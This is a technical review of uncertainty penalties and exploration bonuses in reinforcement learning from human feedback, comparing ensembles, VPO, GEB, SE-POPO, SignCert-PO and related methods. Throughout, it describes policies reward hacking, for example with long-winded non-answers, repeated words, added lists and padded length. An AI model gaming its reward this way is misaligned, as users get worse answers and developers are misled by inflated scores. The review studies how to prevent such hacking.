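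A hack that every reward model scores highly does even better, because the scores differ little and the penalty is small. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long-winded reply that did not answer the question but that all their reward models scored positively. If the hack in the earlier example had σ = 0.1, the best policy at λ = 5 would produce it 38 per cent of the time and the unusual correct answer 0.02 per cent of the time. Shared errors are common enough for this to matter. In an audit by Afrin and Shihab, which measured errors against a separate judge model, averaging four reward models reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

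The penalty can still improve the policy's answers on average. Suppose the true qualities are 0.6 for the conventional answer, 1 for the unusual one and 0 for the hack and the poor answers. Raising λ from 0 to 5 then lifts the average true quality of the policy's answers from 0.55 to 0.60, despite losing the best answer. If the hack's reference probability were only 0.1 per cent, the same change would lower the average from 0.72 to 0.60. In this example, the penalty raises average quality when correct answers hold less than 60 per cent of the probability on high-scoring unfamiliar answers.

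The penalty's effect therefore depends a good deal on how often uncertain scores are wrong, and there is evidence that σ partly predicts this. Xu and colleagues trained a model to compare pairs of answers and measured its uncertainty by distance from the training data. On two benchmarks, the model misranked pairs more often when it was uncertain. Gleave and Irving found a weaker link in an ensemble, where the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Neither result shows that unfamiliar answers are usually overrated. A wrong ranking can also mean that the model underrated the better answer, and an uncertainty penalty makes that mistake worse.

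A better measure of distance might separate good answers from hacks. Miao and colleagues trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to human preferences and used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers. In that model's internal features, the hacked answers were clear outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to those of the starting model. If that held generally, a penalty on distance would spare most good answers. But they did not see the pattern in standard reward models, and the normal answers may not have included good answers that were unusual.

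Yu and colleagues argue that limiting how far the whole distribution can move can block better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. They prefer to penalize each answer separately. This helps when hacks have a larger σ than good answers, but it penalizes answers with the same σ equally.

### When an unusual answer still gains probability

An unusual answer u gains on a conventional answer c when its advantage in estimated reward is larger than its extra penalty:

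μ_u − μ_c > λ(σ_u² − σ_c²)

In the example, the left side of the condition is 0.4 and the right side is 0.15λ, so the break-even point is λ ≈ 2.7. The reference probabilities do not appear in the condition, so they affect how common the unusual answer is at the end but not whether its odds rise or fall. Because the conventional answer has most of the probability in this example, the unusual answer's probability also starts to fall at about the same λ.

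If λ is fixed, β does not affect the break-even point either. Under the Gaussian default it does, because λ = 1/(2β). Lowering β normally lets the policy move further toward high-scoring answers, but here it also increases the uncertainty penalty. The unusual answer gains only if β is above 0.19, and at very large β the KL penalty allows hardly any movement. The best value for the unusual answer is β = 0.375, where its odds against the conventional answer rise only 1.7-fold, from 1 in 90 to about 1 in 53. A designer who ties λ to β in this way therefore cannot make the unusual answer likely by adjusting β. In general, the greatest possible increase under the default is a factor of exp((μ_u − μ_c)²/(2(σ_u² − σ_c²))), assuming the unusual answer has both the higher estimate and the larger variance.

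The penalty has no effect on the best policy when σ is equal across the answers to a prompt. Every answer then loses the same amount of reward, so the odds between any two answers stay the same. The reward model's uncertainty can therefore be very high for a whole prompt without pushing the policy toward conventional answers.

An uncertainty penalty does little harm when the unusual answer's extra penalty is small compared with the reward gap. Because the penalty depends on the variance, σ², a modest reduction in σ helps a great deal. If more data halved the unusual answer's σ from 0.4 to 0.2, its odds at λ = 5 would rise from 0.0003 to 0.14, about 400 times higher.

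A well-calibrated σ also reduces the harm. It matches the size of the reward model's actual errors, so it is small for unusual answers that the model scores reliably. It can't protect every correct answer, because calibration describes groups of answers, and a group with a large average error can still contain some that the model scored correctly.

Calibration tests may also miss overestimated uncertainty, the error that matters most here. All the methods in *RewardUQ*'s main calibration comparison had errors below 0.01 on a measure of how well their confidence bounds held, but that measure only counts bounds that are too narrow. A method that overestimated σ would pass and still penalise unfamiliar answers too much. *RewardUQ* partly addresses this with a separate ranking score, which is higher for methods whose predictions are both confident and correct.

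## Why avoided answers stay uncertain, and how optimism changes that

More data about an unusual answer would shrink both its σ and the penalty. But such data come mostly from sampling the answer and judging the result, and the penalty makes the policy sample it less. The answer therefore stays uncertain, and the policy keeps avoiding it.

In the earlier example with a conventional answer, an unusual correct one and a reward hack, the reference model would need about 1,000 draws to write the unusual answer ten times. The best policy without an uncertainty penalty would need about 36 draws, and the best policy with a penalty of λ = 5 would need about 30,000.

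### Two options and two rules

Learners that track uncertainty often put an interval around each option's estimated value, wide enough that the true value probably lies inside it. The *lower confidence bound* is the estimate minus a margin, and the *upper confidence bound* is the estimate plus that margin. A pessimistic learner picks the option with the highest lower bound, and an optimistic one picks the option with the highest upper bound.

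Suppose the margin is 1/√n after n trials, and a learner has tried two options:

| | Trials | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Option B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The pessimistic learner picks A. Each further trial narrows only A's margin, so A's lower bound rises toward 0.6 while B's stays at 0.25. The learner never tries B again, even though thirteen more trials with the same average would lift B's lower bound above A's current 0.5.

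The optimistic learner picks B. If B's true average is 0.75, its upper bound stays above A's and the learner keeps choosing it. If the first four results were lucky and the true average is 0.4, another 34 trials at that average bring B's upper bound below 0.6, and the learner stops trying it. The learner loses at most 34 × 0.2 = 6.8 in reward over those trials. If B's true average is 0.75, the pessimistic learner loses 0.15 on every trial indefinitely, and its total loss exceeds 6.8 after 46 trials.

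A learner that ignored the margins and compared only averages would also pick B here, but it would go wrong if B's early results had been unlucky. If B's first four trials had averaged 0.5, this learner would have stayed with A. The optimistic learner would still have tried B again, because B's upper bound would have been 1.0.

### Why pessimism suits fixed data

When an optimistic learner overestimates an action's value, it tries the action and uses the result to correct the estimate. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has only a fixed dataset, so it can't collect the data needed to correct a mistake. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why it is then safer to choose actions by a lower bound on their value.

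Suppose one option is worth 0.5 and the dataset contains 100 trials of it. Fifty other options are worth nothing and have one trial each, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of those fifty results averages about 2.25, so a learner that picks the option with the highest average almost always picks a worthless one. If it first subtracts a margin of 3/√n from each average, where n is the option's number of trials, it picks the good option about 96 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues call the problem *spurious correlation*, because the same random errors affect both the estimates and the choice based on them.

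Their guarantee takes one line in this simple setting. Let μ(a) be the true value of option a and Γ(a) its margin. Let â be the option with the highest lower bound and a* the best option. If every interval contains its true value, then

μ(â) ≥ lower(â) ≥ lower(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best option. Poorly tested bad options do no harm, provided the margins are wide enough for every interval to contain the true value. Jin and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee.

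The guarantee is weak when the best option is rare in the data. For option B in the table, it allows a loss of up to 1, so a pessimistic learner can pass over B and still meet the guarantee. Jin and colleagues' penalty is the standard exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Whether to subtract uncertainty or add it depends largely on whether the learner can test the option.

### Pessimistic underexploration

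Learners that gather their own data often use pessimistic estimates anyway. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Vuong and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can trap simulated robots that are learning to move, and names the problem "pessimistic underexploration".

They studied *actor-critic* methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a given situation. An actor that maximises these predictions tends to exploit the ones that are too high. SAC and TD3, two leading methods at the time, therefore train two critics from different starting weights and use the lower prediction. For two predictions Q₁ and Q₂, the minimum is exactly their mean minus their standard deviation:

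min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

It is therefore an approximate lower confidence bound.

The actor draws its actions from a bell curve. Training moves the centre of the curve toward the highest point of the lower bound and narrows the curve around it, because actions away from the peak score worse. This is useful if the peak is real, but the lower bound can peak in the wrong place, for instance where the critics' estimates happen to be close together, while better actions lie where the estimates differ. The actor then settles on the false peak, and its narrow curve rarely produces the distant actions that would correct the critics. SAC also rewards the actor for varying its actions, which stops the curve from shrinking to a single action but does not direct it toward the actions that most need testing.

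As evidence, Ciosek and colleagues plotted the lower bound and the policy for six randomly chosen situations from SAC's training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They point to one as a case of pessimistic underexploration. This shows that the problem occurs, but not how common or harmful it is.

They also found that sampling actions from a bell curve is inefficient. The samples fall equally on both sides of the curve's centre, but recent versions of the policy have usually covered one side already, so about half the samples go to familiar actions.

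Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) separates collecting data from learning, because training the actor on the upper bound would bring back the overestimation that the two critics were meant to prevent. A *target policy* still learns from a lower bound, while a separate *exploration policy* chooses the actions during training. The exploration policy has the same spread as the target policy, but its centre shifts toward actions with a higher upper bound, μ + kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the two critics' predictions. A limit on the KL distance between the two policies keeps the shift small. The upper bound can affect the critics only by changing which actions they receive data about.

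Automatic tuning set k to 4.66 for exploration and the target policy's deduction to 3.65σ, much more than the 1σ implied by taking the minimum. The search did not allow deductions smaller than 1σ, so it could not test whether less pessimism would work better. Still, strong optimism about which actions to try worked together with strong pessimism about which ones to adopt.

OAC's clearest gain was on Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated tasks, where it scored 5,033 ± 147 against 4,586 ± 117 for SAC (90 per cent confidence intervals). One other training setting differed slightly between OAC and SAC. OAC did somewhat better than SAC on Ant and about as well on Walker, and it had a strong final score on Hopper. Results on HalfCheetah varied too much to judge.

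Another test shifted the exploration policy toward a higher lower bound instead of a higher upper bound. This hurt performance on Humanoid, the hardest task, but made little or no difference on the others. Optimism itself, as opposed to merely shifting the exploration policy, therefore helped mostly on Humanoid.

### Frozen reward models and fresh labels

For a language model, sampling can reduce uncertainty only if someone judges the samples and the reward model learns from the judgments. In the simplest set-up, developers train the reward model once and then freeze it. The policy can then write an unusual answer repeatedly without changing that answer's σ, because the reward model receives no new comparisons.

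Adding an uncertainty bonus to a frozen reward model just steers the policy towards the answers whose rewards are most uncertain. In the running example at β = 0.1, adding σ² to each reward raises the share of the unusual correct answer from 27 to 42 per cent, but the hack's share rises just as much. The average true quality falls from 0.55 to 0.52, and further sampling cannot distinguish the two answers.

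*Online* reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in rounds. The policy writes pairs of answers, a person or another model picks the better of each pair, and the developers use the labels to update the reward estimates and the policy. Suppose the labels show that the hack is worth 0, confirm that the unusual answer is worth 1, and reduce σ to 0.1 for both. Without any bonus or penalty, the best policy then gives the unusual answer 38 per cent of the time and almost never gives the hack, for an average quality of 0.75. The policy that started with λ = 5 has an average quality of 0.60 and would take a very long time to collect the same labels.

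Even without an optimism bonus, a policy in this example would often sample the unusual answer, because the answer's estimated reward is high. The bonus matters more when the early estimate is too low. If the reward model scored the unusual answer at 0.5, the best policy would write it 0.4 per cent of the time without the bonus and 1.8 per cent with it.

### One sign for optimism or pessimism

Estimating σ for every answer is expensive with a large language model. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid it by building optimism or pessimism into how the reward function is learned. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function r that minimises

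misfit(r) − s · α · J*(r)

The misfit measures how poorly r fits the labelled comparisons. J*(r) is the highest value of average reward minus KL penalty that any policy could reach if r were correct, and α sets the weight on J*(r).

VPO is optimistic when s = +1, favouring reward functions that give a high value, and pessimistic when s = −1, favouring those that give a low one. Where the data contain many relevant comparisons, changing the rewards makes them fit the data much worse, so the extra term has most effect where comparisons are scarce. VPO achieves this without calculating σ.

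Adding the same constant to every score would raise J* without changing the misfit. VPO rules this out by requiring the average reward over a fixed distribution of *calibration answers* to be zero. For the best policy π_r under r, the quantity r(y) − β·log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer to a prompt and equals J*. Averaging it over the calibration answers removes the first term and leaves

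J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))]

Optimism therefore lowers the probability of the calibration answers, and pessimism raises it. If those answers come from the reference model, the sign of the extra term determines whether it pushes the policy away from that model or pulls it back.

Cen and colleagues tested both optimistic and pessimistic versions of VPO. On a fixed set of science questions, they compared the pessimistic version with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

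With new data, optimism had drawbacks at first. In a simulation with ten options, optimistic VPO lost slightly more reward than plain estimation over the first 100 rounds but did better in the long run. In text summarisation, VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but eventually became higher. The stronger of the two optimism settings tested did better in direct comparison with DPO.

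On general chat, VPO's advantage over DPO was mostly that it improved faster. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a judge model compares answers with those of a strong baseline, and the main score corrects for length. After one round, VPO had a win rate of 22.5 per cent and DPO had 20.5. After three rounds, both had 22.2.

### When an exploration bonus cancels out

Researchers proposed two similar methods at about the same time, SELM and XPO (exploratory preference optimisation). *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) proved that the theoretical bonus behind this approach can have no effect under a KL penalty.

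Using the best policy for a reward function r, they write the bonus as

J*(r) = β · log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)]

where the average is over the reference model's answers. Every policy π is the best policy for the reward r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting this reward turns exp(r/β) into π(y)/π_ref(y). The average of that ratio over the reference model's answers is the sum of π(y) over all answers, which is 1, and log 1 = 0. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, so training with it favours the same policies as training without it.

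This substitution also fixes the free constant in the reward so that J* is zero. VPO's calibration condition fixes the constant differently, so in theory its bonus does not cancel. Li and colleagues object to VPO's practical version because it uses rejected answers as the calibration answers, and the average reward of those answers need not be zero. They also accept that the earlier methods can work, because the practical versions use approximations that leave part of the bonus in place.

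The bonus cancels out under the usual KL penalty, but with several other divergences it pulls the policy toward the reference model, whereas exploration requires moving away from it.

Li and colleagues propose a simple requirement for an optimistic bonus: the less often earlier policies sampled an answer, the more the bonus should favour it. In practice, they use the reference model to stand in for the earlier policies. One version of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) under a KL penalty is

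−E_ref[π(y)] = −Σ π_ref(y) · π(y)

Increasing an answer's probability reduces this bonus in proportion to the answer's probability under the reference model. An answer with a reference probability of 0.20 therefore gets a hundred times the downward push of one at 0.002. In training, GEB applies this push only to rejected answers, to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones.

They tested three versions of GEB on chat requests, with a reward model supplying new labels over three rounds. Under the KL penalty, the uncorrected bonus gave exactly the same results as DPO, as the proof predicts. GEB did slightly better:

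| Win rate against the starting model | DPO | XPO | VPO | GEB (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | 78.4% | 79.7% | 78.6% | 79.7–81.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 73.1% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 74.3–75.0% |

The improvement was larger on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues removed 5,000 training problems that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, could solve within two attempts, and trained it on the remaining 12,000. Average pass@16 over three benchmarks was 56.9 per cent with DPO and between 61.9 and 62.8 per cent with GEB. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, pass@16 was 23.2 per cent with DPO and between 28.2 and 29.5 per cent with GEB. This is good evidence that discouraging familiar wrong answers can help a policy find correct ones it rarely samples.

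On the chat requests, wording was hardly more or less varied with GEB than with DPO. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB. GEB worked well when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main training loss. A larger bonus interfered with learning, and a smaller one had little effect.

GEB favours answers that are rare under the reference model, whether or not their reward is uncertain. A reward model may already predict with confidence that a rare answer is bad. GEB needs little computation because it does not distinguish rare answers from uncertain ones, so it relies on the labels to rule out bad rare answers.

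### Choosing comparisons that teach something

A new label adds little information if its result was almost certain. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this problem in methods that compare each new answer with one from the reference model.

They use the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer y to answer z is

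1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Suppose two new answers have rewards 5 and 6 points above the reference answer, so they beat it 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time. Separating these win rates by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons with the reference for each new answer. When the new answers are compared directly with each other, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

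Chen and colleagues therefore periodically replace the comparison model with the latest trained policy. Their method, SE-POPO, also bases the exploration bonus on the estimated chance of winning a comparison instead of on estimated reward. They prove that the number of samples it needs grows as the seventh power of the range of rewards, while the earlier guarantees grew exponentially. The seventh power also grows quickly, so the improvement matters mainly when rewards differ a great deal.

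A separate test with ordinary DPO compared drawing one answer in each pair from the starting model with drawing both from the current policy. Win rates were similar after two rounds, at 86.8 and 87.0 per cent respectively, but after three rounds they were 89.4 and 91.2 per cent. Comparisons with the starting model had become less informative as the policy improved.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, SE-POPO's win rate was 40.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. The differences were much smaller on new prompts judged by the reward model used in training, where the rates were 73.3, 73.0 and 72.4 per cent.

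### When plain estimates are enough

Optimism may be unnecessary if the KL penalty is strong. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that when a learner uses its plain reward estimates, with no bonus or deduction, its total loss compared with the best policy grows only as log T over T rounds. In their simulations, this approach did about as well as more elaborate methods.

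The proof relies on a limit to how far the best policy can move from the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward estimate satisfies

exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β)

At β = 1, the policy gives every answer at least 37 per cent of its reference probability, so it keeps collecting data about answers it currently underrates. At β = 0.1, this minimum falls to one 22,000th of the reference probability, so an answer with a reference probability of 1 per cent could become as rare as one in 2.2 million.

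The guarantee contains the same factor exp(1/β), which is about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, so it is not useful in practice for a penalty that weak. Li and colleagues cite the paper that introduced XPO, which similarly showed that relying on the policy's own randomness can require a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

The algorithm also draws the second answer in every pair from the reference model. An answer that the reference model writes 1 per cent of the time therefore keeps receiving labels, however rarely the policy writes it. Chen and colleagues criticise this kind of comparison, but their objection applies mainly to large reward gaps. Comparisons with the reference model remain informative when rewards differ by at most 1. Drawing some of the labelled answers from the reference model is an easy way to break the loop for answers that it already writes fairly often, but does little for an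 answer that it writes one time in a million.

### The price of optimism

An optimistic bonus sends the policy to the same uncertain answers that a pessimistic penalty is meant to avoid. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how scarce data can lead to reward hacking, as the policy moves toward answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Optimism speeds up that movement, which is useful only if new labels arrive soon enough to correct the scores. The paper's optimistic method has a guarantee for many kinds of divergence, but it has to calculate uncertainty in every round, which can take a lot of computation.

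The chat experiments with VPO, GEB and SE-POPO each had only three rounds. Within a round, the policy trains on existing labels, so an optimistic error can grow before new labels correct it. New labels don't help if the judge makes the same mistake as the reward estimate. If a judge prefers long or confident answers regardless of quality, a policy that explores more widely will find such answers sooner, and the labels will reinforce them.

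The evidence for this drawback is limited and mixed. Chen and colleagues report that the exploratory methods wrote slightly longer answers, averaging 2,346 for XPO and 2,358 for SE-POPO against 2,257 for DPO, an increase of about 4 per cent. They attribute the extra length to the bonus, which lowers the probability of the comparison answers and so indirectly favours longer ones. But both methods scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length and uses a different judge from the one in training, so the gains did not come only from exploiting the training judge. Cen and colleagues found that VPO's answers after three rounds were no longer than DPO's.

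OAC reduces the risk by using optimism only to collect data and keeping the final policy cautious. Developers of language models could similarly gather labels with an optimistic policy, then train the final policy pessimistically on all of them. An unusual answer that received good labels during exploration would then have a small σ, so the final penalty would hardly affect it.

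## What experiments with pessimistic reward models found

A stronger uncertainty penalty should make unusual answers rarer, but most experiments have tested whether the penalty prevents reward hacking. Their results still show whether a policy trained with the penalty improves on its starting model, and a few also show how far the policy moved from that model.

### The first ensemble experiments

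Coste and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' set-up with a "gold" reward model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and each of the five proxy reward models had 44 million in the main runs. In some runs, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human judges.

With best-of-n sampling, the minimum and the variance penalty both prevented overoptimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Plain averaging did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over that of a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

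Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, twenty times as much, which lowered the policy's quality. In this experiment, caution about uncertain answers let the designers weaken the penalty on every departure from the reference model. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry that cautious rewards suppress exploration.

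The policies also moved far, with most runs reaching KL distances of up to 150. The paper estimates KL by averaging half the squared log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, and at such distances this estimate can differ greatly from the true divergence.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models' scores for the policy's answers differed. With noisy labels, the variance of these scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20 per cent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty steered the policy away from answers with widely differing scores, as the theory predicts. The gold score was also higher with the penalty, so the policy probably avoided more overrated answers than good ones.

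### Averaging did most of the work

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, so the reward models in an ensemble could differ in pretraining as well as in the final training on preferences. Summaries picked as the best of 64 by one large reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. The win rate was 87.3 per cent with the mean score of five reward models that shared their pretraining. With five separately pretrained models, it was 90.0 per cent for the mean, 89.5 for the mean minus one standard deviation, and 88.3 for the minimum. The gain came from averaging varied models, and the two more cautious scoring rules did not increase it.

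Reinforcement learning on dialogue gave similar results. The table shows scores for ensembles of separately pretrained models, measured by a larger reward model that was not used in training.

| Size of each reward model | KL penalty β | One model | Mean of five | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 2.25 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
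| 220 million | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

With a strong KL penalty, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Hahami and colleagues predict this, because in their formula all the rules converge on the mean as β grows. With a weak KL penalty, an ensemble helped a lot, but subtracting the standard deviation made little difference with large reward models and lowered the score with small ones. Ensembles with different pretraining also matched or beat the alternatives when scored by a separate judge model, at a smaller KL distance from the starting model.

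Eisenstein and colleagues found that several reward hacks persisted after training on the ensemble's mean score. About half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and a policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. These measurements used the mean rather than a cautious rule, but a penalty on disagreement does little against a hack that all the reward models score highly.

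### A less favourable comparison in 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty weighting with several newer methods. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5, two families of open language models, on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They used a gold model to measure how often each policy's answer beat a reference answer.

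Their baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. The baseline had a KL penalty but no uncertainty penalty. For uncertainty weighting, they used three reward models and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues used five models and the variance. Results marked with an asterisk come from a single run, and the others are averages over three runs.

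| Task and policy | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | Uncertainty weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1%* |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8%* |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3%* |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9%* |

On Pythia 1B, uncertainty weighting made the policy much worse than its starting model. The policy appears to have found a hack that the ensemble failed to penalise enough, as one sample summary is mostly the word "help" repeated. Staying too close to the starting model can't explain the result, because a policy that never moved would have kept its win rate of 15.7 per cent. Larger reward models did not help, with a win rate of 5.9 per cent in one run. A judge from an unrelated model family also ranked uncertainty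 weighting last.

On Qwen 1.5B, uncertainty weighting more than doubled the starting model's win rate but ended 7.3 points behind Dr.GRPO. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it may be real, but each method was run only three times. Win rates alone also cannot show whether the policy gave up good unusual answers or learned some bad ones.

The AlpacaFarm results look most like those of a policy that barely changed during training. Dr.GRPO made both models worse, while uncertainty weighting left their scores almost unchanged. However, both results rest on one run, and a policy can change without changing its score. For example, its win rate would stay the same if it improved its answers to one prompt in ten and worsened its answers to another one in ten.

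A change in win rate does set a minimum for how far the policy moved. If the starting model wins with probability q and the trained policy with probability p, the KL distance between them must be at least

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For uncertainty weighting with Qwen 1.5B, this minimum is 0.23 on summarisation and about 0.00005 on AlpacaFarm. The AlpacaFarm minimum is so low that the actual distance could be almost anything. Ono and colleagues report KL curves for summarisation, which do not show the distance on AlpacaFarm.

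The results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because the two studies used different ensembles, deductions, gold models and training algorithms. Together, the studies suggest that uncertainty weighting can work well, but its success depends heavily on the set-up.

### One worst case for all answers or one for each

Ono and colleagues also criticise a different kind of pessimism, in which a single worst-case reward model judges all of a policy's answers. Suppose a reward model's last layer computes w·h + b from an answer's features h, and an adversary may shift the weights w by any δ with length at most ε. The shift changes the policy's average reward by δ·E[h], where E[h] is the average of its answers' features. The most harmful shift points directly against E[h], which makes the worst-case average

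E[r] − ε · ‖E[h]‖

The deduction depends only on the average features of the policy's answers. An individual answer adds to it if its features point in the same direction as that average, whether or not its score is reliable. Ono and colleagues conclude that one shared worst case penalises reliable and unreliable answers alike. This is slightly overstated, since answers with different features can contribute different amounts, but the difference does not depend on reliability. The lemma does not explain the poor results of uncertainty weighting, because an ensemble's variance differs from answer to answer.

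Their own method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), gives each answer a separate adversary. The smallest shift in w that can flip the sign of the answer's advantage A has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h̄ is the average of the features in the group of answers to the same prompt. SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5. If the first lies at distance 1 from the group's average features, its Δ is 0.5 and it keeps 80 per cent of its advantage. If the second lies at distance 4, its Δ is 0.125 and it keeps 20 per cent. At distance 6 the multiplier would be −0.2, and training would lower the probability of an answer that the reward model rated above average.

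Unusual features therefore still count against a promising answer. An unusual answer rated slightly below average can also gain probability. In practice, the method mostly reduced the weight of answers with small advantages, while distance from the average varied much less. A version that ignored distance won 54.3 per cent of comparisons on Pythia 1B, against 60.0 per cent for the full method.

The paper illustrates the idea with a toy problem of eight options, two of which are hacks whose features no other option shares. SignCert-PO suppresses both, but it would also have suppressed them if they had been the best options, because Δ depends only on the features and the proxy reward, not on true quality. On real summaries, however, the reward model agreed with the gold model more often about answers with a larger Δ, so Δ is a useful measure of reliability on average.

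### How much caution was too much

SignCert-PO sets ε to reverse the updates for a chosen share of the answers in each batch. Ono and colleagues varied this share, which is one of the few direct tests of how the amount of caution affects the result.

| Share of updates reversed | None (Dr.GRPO) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B win rate | 21.0% | 20.3% | 30.1% | 49.8% | 60.0% | 53.4% |
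| Qwen 1.5B win rate | 66.9% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 63.7% | 60.1% | 53.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy on Qwen 1.5B answers | 65.8% | 67.1% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% |

On Pythia, whose reward model was weak, more caution helped until the share reached about 40 per cent. On Qwen, every increase lowered the win rate, even though the policy stayed among answers the reward model could rank more accurately. This is good evidence that caution can reduce quality when the reward model is already fairly good. The most cautious Qwen policy still won almost twice as often as its starting model, and the runs lasted only 500 steps, so slower learning may explain part of the drop in win rate.

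The KL penalty remained necessary. On Pythia 1B at β = 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. At β = 0.005 and β = 0.01, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate and gold score than Dr.GRPO. Raising β kept the Dr.GRPO policy closer to the reference model, but its best gold score was still lower than SignCert-PO's, which peaked at a moderate distance from the reference model.

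Much of SignCert-PO's advantage came from avoiding a late collapse. On Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO's win rate reached 55.8 per cent during training but finished at 21.0 per cent, while SignCert-PO's best was 62.1 per cent. A designer with a reliable way to decide when to stop training could have kept most of the benefit. Periodically retraining the reward model to stay accurate on the policy's current answers raised Dr.GRPO's final win rate to 57.6 per cent in one run.

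### Pessimistic policies that moved away

Some pessimistic methods aim to let the policy move away from its starting model. Dai, Chen and colleagues argue that a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point even where the reward model is reliable (*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 2025). Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), penalises only unfamiliar answers.

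BSPO learns which tokens could come next in the reward model's training data. It estimates the value of these supported tokens in the ordinary way and assigns the lowest possible value to any other token the policy picks. In theory, a policy that uses only supported tokens has the same values as it would without the penalty, so the penalty doesn't restrict its choice among them.

Dai and colleagues tested whether their reward model was more accurate on supported answers by having it compare a policy's answers with those of the starting model. It picked the better answer 75.9 per cent of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, and 58.1 per cent of the time otherwise. The gap justifies caution about unsupported answers, though 58.1 per cent is still better than chance. BSPO discards the information left in those scores and penalises any answer with even one unsupported token.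 A rare answer keeps its reward if all its tokens are supported, but BSPO blocks a good answer that needs an unsupported token, however promising it looks.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which estimates uncertainty from the last layer of one reward model and then trains the policy against a pessimistic reward chosen from a region around the original. The region's shape depends on the reward model's training data, so AdvPO is less crude than the equal-sided shift in the lemma. In tests on dialogue and summarisation, AdvPO reduced overoptimisation without the extra computation an ensemble requires.

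Ono and colleagues wrote their own implementations of BSPO and AdvPO for their comparison. Asterisks again mark single runs.

| Task and policy | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
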